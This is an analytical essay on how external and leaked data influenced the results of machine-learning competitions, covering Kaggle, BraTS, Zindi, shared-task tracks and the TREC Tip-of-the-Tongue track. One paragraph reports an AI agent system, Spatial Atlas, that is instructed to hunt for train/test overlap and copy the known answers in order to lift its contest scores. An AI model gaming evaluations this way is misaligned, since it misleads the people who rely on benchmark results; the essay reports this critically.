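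The organisers had not told entrants that some of the test data was public. Entrants soon found much of it and posted about it on the forum, where many complained that using it was unfair and that the public leaderboard had become less useful. The anger eased when people shared programs that let everyone download the data.

The safeguard failed at one site, where staff believed their readings were private but entrants found an online interface that gave access to them. The organisers removed that site from the final scoring towards the end of the contest.

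Miller and colleagues conclude that no contestant had an unfair advantage from the public data. This seems right as far as overlap is concerned, unless there was another public site that nobody reported. But the data could still help a team build a better system. The first-place team trained on some of it, and the third-, fourth- and fifth-place teams used it to decide how to weight their models. It suited that purpose well because teams could check models trained on 2016 data against real readings from a later year.

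The winners' errors ranged from 1.231 to 1.237, where lower is better, and neighbouring teams were only 0.001 or 0.002 apart. A small benefit from the public readings could have changed their order. The winners had equal access to these readings but used them differently, so the ranking partly reflects those differences.

The organisers now advise against using public data even for the public leaderboard, because in their experience the frustration outweighed the benefit. They say that if a contest does include public data, entrants should know from the start.

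### A published graph of the earthquake test data

Public information can help a team even if it does not contain the answer to any particular test case. In 2019, Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) and its partners held a Kaggle contest on predicting laboratory earthquakes. It drew 4,521 teams and offered $50,000 in prizes. *Laboratory earthquake forecasting* (Johnson, Rouet-Leduc and colleagues, 2021) describes the equipment, in which a machine pushes a steel block between two others, with layers of tiny glass beads in the gaps. The block sticks while pressure builds up, then slips. Each slip is a miniature earthquake, and a sensor records the vibrations throughout.

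The organisers gave teams one long recording for training. The test set was 2,624 snippets, each about 0.04 seconds long, from another part of the same experiment. For each snippet, teams had to predict how many seconds remained until the next slip. The score was the average error in seconds.

The laboratory had already published work on the experiment. About a month before the deadline, someone reported on the forum that a graph in an academic article matched the training recording exactly, according to Towards Data Science's *How to LB probe on Kaggle*. The graph continued past the training data into what looked like the 108 seconds of test data. Sculley and colleagues confirm that a paper had included a graph and some summary statistics of the test data, and that a few teams took advantage of it.

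The graph showed roughly how long the gaps between earthquakes were, but not where in those 108 seconds a given snippet came from. A team could use the gap lengths to estimate how the answers were distributed. If a gap lasts ten seconds, snippets taken evenly from it have answers spread evenly between ten and zero. A team that knows the test gaps are mostly long can train on the long gaps in its own recording and drop the short ones.

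Johnson and colleagues report that the entrant in second place, a physicist competing alone as JunKoda, changed the training set based on figures in earlier published work. The scores of the teams from second to fifth place differed by only about 0.001, so the change could have decided second place. There is no reported score for the same system without it.

The graph is much less likely to have decided who won. The winning team, The Zoo, led the others by about 30 times that margin. It also chose training data to resemble the test data, but by comparing the training recording with the test snippets, which every team had. JunKoda might have got much of the same benefit that way, without the published figures.

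The organisers let the ranking stand. In their paper, they mention JunKoda's use of published figures without objecting to it. They are more critical of the teams that compared their training data with the test snippets. They call this a form of "data snooping" because it made the test set more like a validation set. They suggest that researchers could apply the same idea legitimately by comparing different parts of the training data.

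### A deepfake team removed over permissions

The best-known dispute about external data arose in the Deepfake Detection Challenge and did not involve test answers. Facebook, now Meta, launched the competition in December 2019 with partners from industry and universities. It offered $1 million in prizes, and more than 2,000 people built systems to detect videos in which software had replaced one person's face with another's. The organisers supplied about 115,000 videos for training and tested the final systems on 10,000 that entrants never saw.

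All Faces Are Real, the team at the top of the preliminary ranking, had added faces from two outside sources. One was a set of YouTube videos under the Creative Commons CC-BY licence, which allows reuse, including commercial reuse, if the creator is credited. The other was Flickr-Faces-HQ, an existing collection of photographs.

The rules of the Deepfake Detection Challenge allowed external data. According to Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020), teams had to make sure it was "available to use by all participants of the competition" at no cost, and had to post access to it on the forum before the deadline. The disqualified team said it had met these conditions.

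When Facebook and Kaggle reviewed the winning entries, they asked the team for further permissions or licences from the people who appeared in its data. The team could not provide them because it had no way of identifying those people. Facebook then removed the top two teams from the prize places and stated that both had used external data that the rules did not allow.

Facebook argued that a licence to use a video does not settle the rights of the people in it. The team reported being told that some of its data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights". The organisers had prioritised consent from the start. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) explains that they paid 3,426 actors, who all agreed to let software alter their faces, because many earlier datasets did not guarantee that their subjects had agreed to this.

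All Faces Are Real replied that it had followed the rule on external data. Facebook and Kaggle had told the team that it broke separate rules on the documentation that winners must submit. The team asked why Kaggle had never made clear that external data had to meet those stricter requirements too. Selim Seferbekov, who eventually won, had asked on the forum about using YouTube videos, but nobody answered his question for three months.

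Both sides had a point, but the organisers were in the better position to prevent the dispute.

 They wrote both sets of rules, and they could have answered Seferbekov's question while teams still had time to change their data.

Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) still lists the team All Faces Are Real, but in seventh place, with an error score of 0.445315 against the winner's 0.42798. That result may come from a different submission by the team. The list omits the score of the entry that Facebook removed, so it doesn't show how much the extra faces helped.

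The five prizewinners had also benefited from external data, because they all started from pretrained image networks. They trained these networks further only on the videos provided. The dispute was therefore about which outside data the team had permission to use, and no one involved accused the team of having test videos.

Several experienced Kaggle competitors protested that the decision was unfair. The team was unlikely to receive compensation, since the rules limited damages to out-of-pocket expenses of at most ten dollars.

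A later deepfake contest, Deepfakes1M, has a much shorter rule. Its *Challenge Details* page permits external data and pretrained models only if they are public. This rule wouldn't have settled the 2020 dispute, because the YouTube videos were public too.

### Suspicions and known leaks in 2026

The closest recent parallel is an unproven suspicion about the AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge, which ran on the contest platform Zindi from November 2025 to February 2026 with €35,000 in prizes. Teams adapted language models to find the causes of faults in telecommunications networks.

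Two days before the deadline, an entrant asked in *Question on Phase 2 verification* (2026) whether the organisers would retrain the top systems from the submitted code and declared data. The entrant pointed out that the organisers could hardly tell from running the finished model whether a team had trained on the test data, and that retraining would take a lot of time and computing power. A team that has the test questions but not the answers could still train on them using pseudo-labels.

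The next day, a forum post titled *Evaluation Fairness* (2026) claimed that some participants were training on the test set. The reply said that the worry came from one very high score, that the participant behind it did not appear to have trained on the test set, and that the organisers would try to check. This is weak evidence of cheating, but it shows how hard it is for an honest team to prove that it earned a very high score.

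AI agents pose a different problem because they can be told about leaks in old contests. *Spatial Atlas* (2026) describes an agent system with a register of such leaks. When the system recognises a listed contest, it adds a hint to the instructions for the model that writes its code. The register's only entry so far is for Random Acts of Pizza, a Kaggle contest on predicting which online requests for a free pizza would succeed.

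The system's instructions also direct the model to look for leaks in all other contests, for instance by searching for rows that appear in both the training and test files. If more than half of the rows overlap, the model is to copy the known answers. A careful organiser would run the same search to remove the duplicates. The developers disclose these instructions but have not measured how often the search succeeds, so its effect on the system's scores is unknown.

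Some suspicious scores come from leaks in the competition's own files. In June, BigZ (2026) warned in *Critical Data Leakage* that anyone could get a perfect score in another Zindi contest from the order of the rows. File timestamps had similarly revealed the answers in the Kaggle contest on extraterrestrial signals.

### How far the known cases can be generalised

These cases show that external data can decide a contest and that ordinary precautions can fail. Replacing names with numbers did not hide the people in the Flickr network, and ASHRAE's organisers missed a public source despite planning for public data.

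These cases are much weaker evidence of how large the effect usually is. Only the PetFinder.my case has scores for the same entry with and without the outside information, and it was an extreme case in which a team copied answers and hid them. Cases with large effects, large prizes or angry competitors are more likely to attract attention, so the typical effect of external data could be much smaller.

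Nobody can work out from these cases how often external data decides or disrupts a competition. That would require knowing how many contests were affected, including those where nobody noticed, and how many were checked thoroughly. Sculley and colleagues list many kinds of leak from more than a decade of Kaggle contests, including old copies of test data left in public and near-duplicates of test cases, but give no rate.

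They do argue that thousands of teams working on the same problem find leaks quickly and share them. This fits flaws in data that everyone can see, as in the energy and earthquake contests, where entrants posted public sources on the forum before the deadline. It does not fit PetFinder.my, where a team had a reason to keep quiet, rivals could not inspect its private code, and the fraud lasted nine months.

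Narayanan and colleagues warned in 2011 that inspecting a team's code would catch one that looked up the answers, but might miss one that trained its model on recovered answers to close a small gap. In the second case, the answers would be spread across a very large number of parameters, with no list for an inspector to find.

BestPetting left such a list, but finding it still took unusual patience. Several people had volunteered to help PetFinder.my use the winning systems, but as far as Minixhofer knows, only he kept at it.

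## One team's scores with and without external data: brain tumour segmentation in 2018

An ordinary competition entry can show the effect of external data if the team scores its system with and without it. Isensee, Kickingereder and colleagues did this in *No New-Net* (2018) for their entry to the brain tumour contest BraTS 2018, where they finished second of 64 teams.

The title is a comment on how researchers kept proposing new network designs for segmentation. The team had tried several and found that they added nothing to a well-trained U-Net, the older design on which nnU-Net is also based, so they kept the network plain and worked on its training. Extra data was one of four changes they tested by ablation.

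### How the team scored its system

BraTS scored three nested regions. The whole tumour includes the swelling around it, the tumour core excludes the swelling, and the enhancing tumour is the part of the core that takes up contrast dye. Each region's score is the Dice coefficient, which the team multiplied by 100, so a perfect outline scores 100.

An error of the same size lowers Dice more in a small region than in a large one. If a system misses 100 voxels of a 1,000-voxel region and gets everything else right, its Dice is 94.7. If it misses 100 voxels of a 200-voxel region, its Dice is 66.7. Some patients have no enhancing tumour, and for them BraTS gave 100 if the system marked none and 0 if it marked even one voxel. Because of this rule, the team could raise its average for that region by 2.74 points, without changing the network, by relabelling the enhancing tumour in every prediction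 that contained very little of it.

The organisers provided 285 cases with reference outlines, and the team tested its system on them by five-fold cross-validation. It split the cases into five groups of 57, trained a network on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been tested once. Each case's score therefore came from a network that had not trained on that case, at least within the provided data.

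The team also uploaded predictions for the 66 validation cases, whose outlines only the organisers had, by averaging the predictions of the five networks. It based its main conclusions on cross-validation because an average over 285 cases varies less by chance than one over 66. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), a study of how to compare systems when labelled data is scarce, also finds that cross-validation reduces this random variation surprisingly well.

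### Training one network on two datasets

The team took external data from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a contest with several segmentation tasks, which had released 484 labelled brain tumour cases from older BraTS editions. The team also used scans from its own institution, though the paper doesn't give their number.

Annotators in different projects may draw the boundary of the same region differently, which gives a network trained on both sets of outlines contradictory examples. To avoid this, Isensee and colleagues gave the network two final layers, one for each dataset. Each final layer learned only from its own dataset's outlines, while the rest of the network learned from both. The network could learn the general appearance of tumours from the extra scans without adopting those annotators' conventions for drawing boundaries. The team combined the BraTS cases with each of two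 external sources separately, so it could measure the effect of each.

### A gain that mostly disappeared

All the versions in this table use the same network and the same other improvements. They differ only in their training data.

| Training data | Tested on | Enhancing tumour | Whole tumour | Tumour core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provided only | Cross-validation, 285 cases | 76.78 | 90.30 | 83.55 |
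| Provided and public | Cross-validation, 285 cases | 78.62 | 91.75 | 85.69 |
| Provided and hospital | Cross-validation, 285 cases | 76.32 | 90.35 | 84.36 |
| Provided only | Validation, 66 cases | 80.66 | 90.92 | 85.22 |
| Provided and public | Validation, 66 cases | 80.46 | 91.21 | 85.77 |
| Provided and hospital | Validation, 66 cases | 80.95 | 91.15 | 86.60 |

In cross-validation, the public cases raised the three scores by 1.84, 1.45 and 2.14 points. On the validation cases, they lowered the enhancing-tumour score by 0.20 and raised the other two by only 0.29 and 0.55. The average gain fell from 1.81 points to 0.21.

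Adding the hospital cases lowered the enhancing-tumour score by 0.46 points in cross-validation but raised it by 0.29 on the validation set, where it also raised the tumour-core score by 1.38. Someone choosing between the two sources would have picked the public data based on cross-validation alone, but probably the hospital's based on the validation scores alone.

The team had also measured the effect of the public cases before it added the relabelling step and a second training objective. The gains were then 2.13, 1.31 and 2.41 points, close to the later figures, so the cross-validation gain did not depend much on those two additions.

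### Possible copies among the public cases

Isensee and colleagues suspected that overlap had inflated the cross-validation scores. The Decathlon had given its cases new names, so the team could not match them to the BraTS cases. A patient in the held-back group might also have been among the public cases used for training, perhaps with a different outline.

The origin of the Decathlon's data makes this likely. According to *A large annotated medical image dataset* (2019), which describes the collection, its brain tumour cases are a subset of the data from BraTS 2016 and 2017. The 2017 training set was the same as the 2018 one. The BraTS organisers' summary, *Identifying the Best Machine Learning Algorithms for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2018), lists 200 training cases for 2016 and 285 for 2017, a total of 485, which is one more than the Decathlon released. The match could be a coincidence.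 If it isn't, nearly all of the 285 cases were also in the public data, and the team had gained only about 200 others.

Such copies could well have had different labels. According to the University of Pennsylvania, the organisers made the 2014 to 2016 outlines by merging the output of earlier programs. For 2017 they discarded those outlines, and experts drew new ones on the scans taken before surgery. A network could therefore have trained on a test patient's scan with an older, rougher outline.

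Even a small benefit from copies could explain the drop. The team also split the public cases into five groups. If it did so at random, any given copy would be in the training portion four times out of five. If all 285 cases had copies, an average gain of 2 points when a case's copy was in the training portion would account for the 1.6-point drop.

The validation cases may also have included some public scans, since the organisers reused relabelled ones in the later BraTS datasets.

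The team could have compared the images instead of the names, but the paper doesn't mention an attempt. *FSS-UBrain* (2026) compared both case names and fingerprints computed from the image data for several later BraTS editions. After excluding cases that matched the 2020 collection, it had one case left from 2019. An exact fingerprint might still have missed copies in the Decathlon, because its organisers had reformatted the images.

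### How much 66 cases can show

The gain may also have disappeared by chance. If one version marks a stray voxel in a patient without enhancing tumour and the other marks none, that patient alone changes the validation average by 1.5 points. The three enhancing-tumour scores on the validation set are within half a point of each other.

The team's enhancing-tumour scores varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 23.93 points on the final test set. With that much variation, an average over 66 cases has a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. The margin narrows only gradually with more cases. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) gives an interval of 0.753 to 0.809 for a recent system's average enhancing-tumour score on 435 cases.

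The difference between two versions is more certain than either average, because a scan that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The margin depends on how much the difference varies from patient to patient, which the paper doesn't report. If the standard deviation of the difference were 10 points, the margin on 66 cases would be about 2.4 points, and the true effect of the public cases on the enhancing-tumour score could lie between −2.6 and +2.2. That range includes the 1.84-point gain from cross-validation.

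The gain shrank in all three regions, which is some evidence against chance, but the regions are nested parts of the same tumours in the same patients, so the three results are not independent. The two tests also used different systems. Cross-validation tested single networks, each trained on 228 of the provided cases, whereas the validation scores came from averaging five networks that had trained on all 285 between them. The gain may have shrunk because extra data helps a stronger system less.

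Given where the public cases came from, overlap probably explains part of the drop. These figures are too imprecise to say how much.

### A test score with no counterpart

For the final test, the team combined the five networks trained with public cases and the five trained with hospital cases. This was a sensible hedge, because the team did not have to decide which of the two tests to believe. The combination scored 77.88 for enhancing tumour, 87.81 for whole tumour and 80.62 for tumour core on 191 cases.

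The winner, Myronenko (2018), trained only on the 285 provided cases. *3D MRI brain tumor segmentation using autoencoder regularization* reports scores of 76.64, 88.39 and 81.54 for a combination of ten networks. Extra data evidently wasn't necessary to win, but it may still have helped the team in second place.

BraTS allowed a single submission on the test set, so there is no test score for the runner-up's system without external data, and no way to know whether the team would still have placed second. On the validation cases, the combined system beat the version trained only on the provided data by 0.21, 0.34 and 1.12 points. Some of that gain may come from averaging ten networks instead of five.

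Myronenko says the runners-up used data from their own institution and credits it with "some improvements for the enhancing tumor dice". In their published tables, the hospital data lowered that score in one test and raised it by 0.29 in the other, which is very weak evidence of an improvement.

### Ablations from 2025

More recent entries have similar problems. *Frequency-Aware Ensemble Learning for BraTS 2025 Pediatric Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Yi, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system in a contest on children's brain tumours, which had 261 training cases. One of the system's three networks was pretrained on 1,251 cases from BraTS 2021. On the 91 validation cases, it scored about 1 point higher in Dice than the same kind of network trained from scratch.

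The two networks differed in more than their earlier training. The team also changed the size of the scan sections that the network processed, switched off one training technique and cut the initial learning rate to a tenth. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the network, and lowering it can have a large effect on its own. Durugol, Rokuss and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning and Ensembling Strategy for Pancreatic Tumor Segmentation*, made the same cut when adapting a pretrained network, and its tumour Dice rose from 0.570 to 0.622. A pretrained network often needs a lower rate, so keeping the rate equal would not have been fair either. It would be better to tune each version separately and compare their best results.

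Yi and colleagues also removed the skull from every scan with a program that relied on a pretrained network, so even their network trained "from scratch" benefited from some external data. They got a larger gain without adding any cases, raising an nnU-Net's average Dice from 83% to 85.6% by changing its random starting values.

Some papers report an ablation on a different system from the one the team entered. Balezo, Bourgade and colleagues (2025) won a contest on telling normal from atypical dividing cells in microscope images. In a side experiment reported in *Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv3 Pretrained on Natural Images*, they further trained a pretrained image model on about 260,000 unlabelled cell images, many from outside collections. The balanced accuracy of a simple classifier built on the model then rose from 53.4% to 63.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

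That is a large gain, but the classifier was far weaker than the winning system, which scored 90.8% on the final test without this extra training. The winning system did use about 4,500 labelled external images, which raised the number of atypical cells from 1,748 to 3,674. Balezo and colleagues report no test score for the system without those images, so the effect of the external data on the winning result is unknown.

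### What a team can establish on its own

A team comparing its own scores with and without external data can keep everything else the same, which is almost impossible when comparing two rival entries. It can also test whether private scans help, even if it could never share them. *Three-Phase Scribble-Adaptive Curriculum Learning for autoPETV Grand Challenge* (2026), an entry to a contest on whole-body cancer scans, describes a well-designed comparison. The team added 200 external scans to the training side of every cross-validation split and left the test side unchanged. The provided scans came from two German hospitals and the added ones from a cancer centre in Australia, so duplicates between the two sets are much less likely than when the external data comes from older editions of the same contest.

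Small gains are hard to measure even with a good design. If the difference between two versions varies by 10 points from patient to patient, as assumed above, a team would need about 1,500 test cases to measure the average difference to within half a point. The 800 test cases planned for BraTS 2025 would measure it to within about 0.7 points. The team should also train each version several times, which soon takes a lot of computing when the networks are large.

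Teams also choose which experiments to publish. They have little reason to spend days retraining a successful system without some of its data unless the organisers ask them to, as the BraTS organisers did in 2020. A team that finds no gain from external data will often drop it and not mention it, so published ablations may overstate the usual benefit.

Even a precise ablation by Isensee and colleagues could not have shown whether Myronenko's network would have gained more from the extra scans than their U-Net did.

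## Competitions that ran a restricted track and an open track

Some competitions run two tracks on the same test data. Teams in the restricted track may use only data that the organisers have approved, while teams in the open track may add almost anything they have the right to use. This comes close to having several teams make the same comparison, which is necessary to find out whether external data helps one method more than another.

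Some teams enter both tracks, so each team's open-track result can be compared with its restricted-track result. If a team uses the same method in both, the difference reflects only the extra data and any overlap between that data and the test set, as in an ablation.

Some competitions divide their tracks by criteria other than data. The translation competition WMT, for instance, now separates systems by the openness and size of their models.

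### Grammar correction in 2019

BEA-2019 was a contest on correcting errors in English essays, mostly written by people learning English. Researchers had been training and testing error-correction systems on different collections of text, which made their results hard to compare. *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, by the organisers Bryant, Felice and colleagues, explains that they introduced tracks to control how much corrected text each team had.

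In the Restricted Track, teams could train on four official collections of essays and other writing with corrections marked. In the Unrestricted Track, they could use any data, including private data. Both tracks used a test set of 350 essays.

The score, F0.5, combines precision, the share of a system's corrections that were right, with recall, the share of the necessary corrections that it made:

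F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Precision counts for more than recall. A system with a precision of 73.17% and a recall of 49.50% scores 66.78.

Six teams entered both tracks:

| Team | Restricted | Unrestricted | Change | Data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAIX | 66.78 | 66.78 | 0 | None |
| AIP-Tohoku | 60.97 | 65.57 | +4.60 | Private data from Lang-8, a language-learning site |
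| UFAL | 59.39 | 64.55 | +5.16 | Wikipedia sentences before and after editing |
| BLCU | 58.62 | 59.50 | +0.88 | Private data from Lang-8 |
| Buffalo | 39.06 | 42.33 | +3.27 | Artificial errors in news text |
| Ramaiah | 10.83 | 13.98 | +3.15 | Not reported |

LAIX entered the same system in both tracks, so its results don't show the effect of extra data. The other five all scored higher on the open track, and Bryant and colleagues conclude that the scores help to quantify how much a system can gain from more data alone.

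That is reasonable for these five teams, but they had finished between 9th and 21st of 21 in the Restricted Track. The two best teams there, UEDIN-MS and Kakao&Brain, did not enter the Unrestricted Track, so nobody knows whether UEDIN-MS's system would also have gained five points from more data. LAIX won the Unrestricted Track with its restricted system, scoring 66.78, which was lower than UEDIN-MS's restricted score of 69.47.

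The restriction covered only text with human corrections, so teams could use as much ordinary public text as they liked and insert errors into it themselves. UEDIN-MS trained on 100 million artificial sentences and Kakao&Brain on 45 million. The organisers acknowledge that the restricted entries were therefore not entirely comparable.

A third track instead reduced the corrected text from more than a million sentences to 4,384. UEDIN-MS fell from 69.47 to 64.24 there, and Kakao&Brain from 69.00 to 58.80. The organisers had found no statistically significant difference between the two systems when corrected text was plentiful, but UEDIN-MS led by more than five points when it was scarce. The extra corrected text seems to have helped Kakao&Brain about twice as much, which suggests that its value depends on the method. Either team may also have changed other parts of its system, so the exact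 ratio means little.

### Brain scans with and without a data limit

FOMO25 was a 2025 contest to build foundation models for brain MRI. A foundation model is a general pretrained model that people can adapt to many tasks. Each team first pretrained a network, typically by hiding parts of a scan and training the network to fill them in. The team then fine-tuned the network separately for each of three tasks, training it further on a few labelled examples. Munk, Cerri and colleagues, who organised the contest, report the results in *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026).

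In the Method Track, teams could pretrain only on 60,529 provided scans of 11,187 people, which the organisers had gathered from 16 public sources. According to its website, FOMO25 supplied these scans without any tumour outlines or diagnoses. The Open Track had no limit on pretraining data. Both tracks used the same labelled examples for fine-tuning and the same hidden test set:

| Task | Labelled cases | Test cases | Metrics |
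|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an infarct (tissue killed by a blocked blood supply) | 21 | 320 | AUC |
| Outline a meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain) | 23 | 107 | Dice and a surface-matching score |
| Estimate the patient's age | 200 | 800 | Average error in years, and correlation with true age |

The labelled scans came from India and the United States and the test scans from Denmark, so a system had to handle scans from unfamiliar hospitals as well as very few examples. Many scores were low as a result.

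Sixteen teams entered valid systems, and three of them entered both tracks:

| Team | Track | Infarct AUC | Meningioma Dice | Age error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOMO2JOMO | Method | 0.782 | 0.095 | 10.96 |
| FOMO2JOMO | Open | 0.625 | 0.039 | 6.80 |
| DKFZ_MIC | Method | 0.569 | 0.171 | 13.31 |
| DKFZ_MIC | Open | 0.569 | 0.252 | 13.67 |
| MIPLAB | Method | 0.473 | 0.065 | 11.48 |
| MIPLAB | Open | 0.639 | 0.048 | 14.21 |

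FOMO2JOMO, which won the Method Track, had a lower age-estimation error in the Open Track (6.80 years, down from 10.96), but its AUC for detecting infarcts fell by 0.157. Both changes look too large to be chance. The age improvement is substantial because, judging by the spread of ages in the test set, guessing the average age for every patient would give an error of roughly 14 years. For infarcts, a rough calculation suggests that with 320 test scans, chance differences in which patients were included would rarely shift the difference between two AUCs by more than 0.08.

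The two FOMO2JOMO entries were different systems, however. For the Method Track, the team designed a small network and pretrained it on the provided scans. For the Open Track, it used BrainAgeNeXt, an existing network of a different design that its makers had trained on 11,574 scans labelled with the patients' ages. That is less than a fifth as many scans as the organisers provided, but the labels were exactly what the third task required. Fine-tuning BrainAgeNeXt on the 200 labelled examples brought no improvement, so the team left the network unchanged and only subtracted a constant from the predicted ages.

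The rules of both tracks banned extra labelled data for fine-tuning. The Open Track did not limit pretraining, however, so a team could still use thousands of labelled examples of the target task by choosing a model already trained on them. The fall in error therefore shows that labelled data for the target task can help, but gives little evidence about the value of a larger collection of unlabelled scans.

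The infarct score probably fell because BrainAgeNeXt had been trained only on T1-weighted MRI images, whereas the provided collection was much more varied. The age task also used T1-weighted images, but the infarct task used other kinds. Each team had to start all three tasks from the same pretrained network, so FOMO2JOMO could not keep its better infarct detector and change only the age estimator.

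DKFZ_MIC's entries come closest to a like-for-like comparison. According to Munk and colleagues, the team used the same network, pretraining method, number of training steps and fine-tuning in both tracks. Only the pretraining scans changed, from the provided collection to OpenMind, a public set of 114,570 scans. Dice for meningioma rose from 0.171 to 0.252, while the age error grew slightly. The infarct AUC was the same to three decimal places, which is a little surprising for two separately trained networks. The OpenMind scans may well have helped with outlining tumours, but the team reported only one result per track, and the two collections also differed in content. Repeating the training with new random starting values would show how much of the gain was due to chance.

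MIPLAB didn't use external data in either track. For the Method Track, it fine-tuned a network that the organisers had already trained on the provided scans. For the Open Track, it trained its own network on about 48,000 of those scans, after removing some scan types and poor-quality images. Its infarct AUC was 0.166 higher in the Open Track, and its age error was 2.73 years higher. The infarct gain came from changes in method and data selection, not external data, and was slightly larger than the change from FOMO2JOMO's switch to a different model and dataset.

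Comparing the tracks as a whole doesn't help much either in judging the value of external data. The best infarct AUC was 0.789 in the Method Track and 0.671 in the Open Track, while the best meningioma scores were close, at 0.261 and 0.275 respectively. The Open Track had the better age estimate only because of BrainAgeNeXt. The company Raidium had the largest dataset in the Open Track, pretraining on an estimated million or more scans, but finished sixth, just behind a team that had used 1,143 labelled scans.

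A team's place can also change between tracks because it faces different rivals, even if its system changes little, so scores are safer to compare than places. DKFZ_MIC tied for sixth in the Method Track and came third in the Open Track.

Munk and colleagues say that the comparison between tracks was less informative than they had hoped, because many Open Track teams reused models from a related contest, SSL3D, that had involved a broadly similar amount of pretraining. They also note that the tracks did not separate the effects of data access, data contents and training method.

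### Chinese dialects

ChinaVoices 2026 covered 16 Chinese dialect groups. Teams could enter either or both of two tasks, naming the dialect in a recording and transcribing the speech. *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (Liao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes the data and results.

The organisers supplied about three hours of labelled speech per dialect. In the restricted track, teams could add approved public speech collections and public pretrained models. The open track also allowed a team's own recordings and other private data that the team could legally use. Only the restricted track counted for official rankings and awards.

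The metric for naming dialects was accuracy, averaged over the 16 dialects so that each counted equally. For transcription, the organisers used the character error rate:

error rate = (wrong characters + missing characters + extra characters) / characters in the correct transcript

The character error rate was also averaged over the dialects. If a correct transcript has 100 characters and the system gets eight wrong and leaves out two, its error rate is 10%.

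In each task, four teams have scores in both tracks:

| Task | Team | Restricted | Open | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (error, %) | TeleASR | 11.08 | 7.42 | −3.66 |
| | tencent-asr | 13.48 | 14.38 | +0.90 |
| | Optima | 14.49 | 14.50 | +0.01 |
| | voxmindlabs | 15.67 | 15.68 | +0.01 |
| Dialect naming (accuracy, %) | scy919 | 83.19 | 80.03 | −3.16 |
| | Optima | 78.47 | 80.65 | +2.18 |
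| | zenava.ai | 73.42 | 73.42 | 0 |
| | voxmindlabs | 65.95 | 65.95 | 0 |

TeleASR's error rate fell by a third, but none of the other three transcription teams improved, so the average fall of about 0.7 points across the four doesn't represent any team's result. Liao and colleagues warn against using the results for "estimating the average benefit of external data" and recommend reading them as a sign of what complete systems can achieve under looser rules.

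The external data may well have produced most of TeleASR's gain, but the organisers describe only its restricted system, so readers can't tell what data it added or what else it changed. Changes in method can have effects of a similar size in this task. Five restricted systems that started from the same pretrained speech model had error rates from 11.08% to 13.92%. Private recordings can't explain that 2.84-point difference, although the teams did choose different mixtures from the approved public collections.

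The organisers also checked the restricted results more thoroughly than the open ones, by reproducing the leading systems and testing them on a second set of recordings that they never released. TeleASR's restricted system did slightly better on this set than on the first, with an error rate of 10.70%, and the top three kept their order. The open systems have scores only on the first set, whose audio every team had received. The rules banned training on that audio, and there is no sign that TeleASR did so, but a result on the unreleased recordings would have been much better evidence that its gain holds for new speech.

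In dialect naming, the best open score, 80.65%, was below the best restricted score, 83.19%. The top two teams also swapped places, with scy919 leading Optima by 4.72 points in the restricted track and trailing it by 0.62 in the open one. The extra data may have suited Optima's method better, or scy919 may have entered a weaker system in the open track, which had no official ranking. The open track allowed everything the restricted track did, so scy919 could have come first by entering its restricted system again. Two teams had the same accuracy in both tracks, to a hundredth of a point, and probably entered the same system twice.

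### Self-declared data in a search contest

Some organisers use a single ranking and ask teams to declare their data. TREC, a series of search contests run by the US standards agency NIST, did this in its 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track (here "track" means a separate contest, not a data condition). The task was to find a half-remembered film, person, place or other thing from a long, vague description. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone trying to recall an actor who appears in casino commercials and on a talk show.

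Each description matched one of about 6.4 million Wikipedia articles. For each of 622 test descriptions, a system returned a ranked list of up to 1,000 articles. If the right article was at position r, the system scored 1 / log₂(r + 1) for that description. Position 1 scored 1, position 3 scored 0.5 and position 10 scored about 0.29. A system that missed the article scored 0. The final score was the average across all test descriptions.

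The organisers encouraged teams to use external data. Of the 32 runs (each one system's set of answers), teams declared that 18 used only the provided training data, six used both provided and other data, and eight used only other data.

SRCB, a Ricoh research centre in Beijing, submitted the top four runs, all of which used both the provided data and other data. The best scored 0.6824. The next team's best run, declared as using only provided data, scored 0.4106, and the better of two simple keyword searches entered by the organisers scored 0.1700.

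The winning run used external data at nearly every step. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *SRCB at TREC 2025*, describe how the system worked:

1. A large language model, DeepSeek-V3, turned each description into a list of clues.
2. A search model retrieved 2,000 candidate articles. For films, the team had trained this model partly on a public collection of similar questions. It had also used Wikidata, a database of facts, to cut the 6.4 million articles to about 500,000.
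3. A second model reordered the candidates. Its training data included more of the public questions and, for subjects other than films, synthetic examples written by another language model.
4. Language models also suggested articles from memory, and the system added these to the list.
5. DeepSeek-V3 put the leading candidates in their final order.

The declaration form for the winning run, TREC's *scrb-tot-04* (2025), also states that GPT-5 ranked the top four films. The form lists 5,000 public questions used to train the search model, but the team's paper lists 1,000.

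Two of SRCB's other runs give a rough idea of how much suggestions from memory contributed. TREC's *scrb-tot-01* (2025) summarizes a run that scored 0.6458, without mentioning such suggestions. TREC's *scrb-tot-02* (2025) summarizes a run that used them and scored 0.6700. Both runs used the same public film questions. If the suggestions were the only difference, they added about 0.024, a small part of SRCB's lead. The contribution of the extra questions is unknown because SRCB entered no run without them.

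The declarations also cover less than they appear to. DS@GT, which placed second, declared its best run as "Official only", but Zhou, Mehta and Miyaguchi (2026) explain in *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* that this run used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to suggest articles and rank them. The team made the same declaration for a run that only asked Gemini for suggestions, which scored 0.2962, well above the organisers' keyword searches. This is understandable because the form asked about datasets and the team had not trained Gemini. But Gemini's training data still reached the system, and it was clearly useful.

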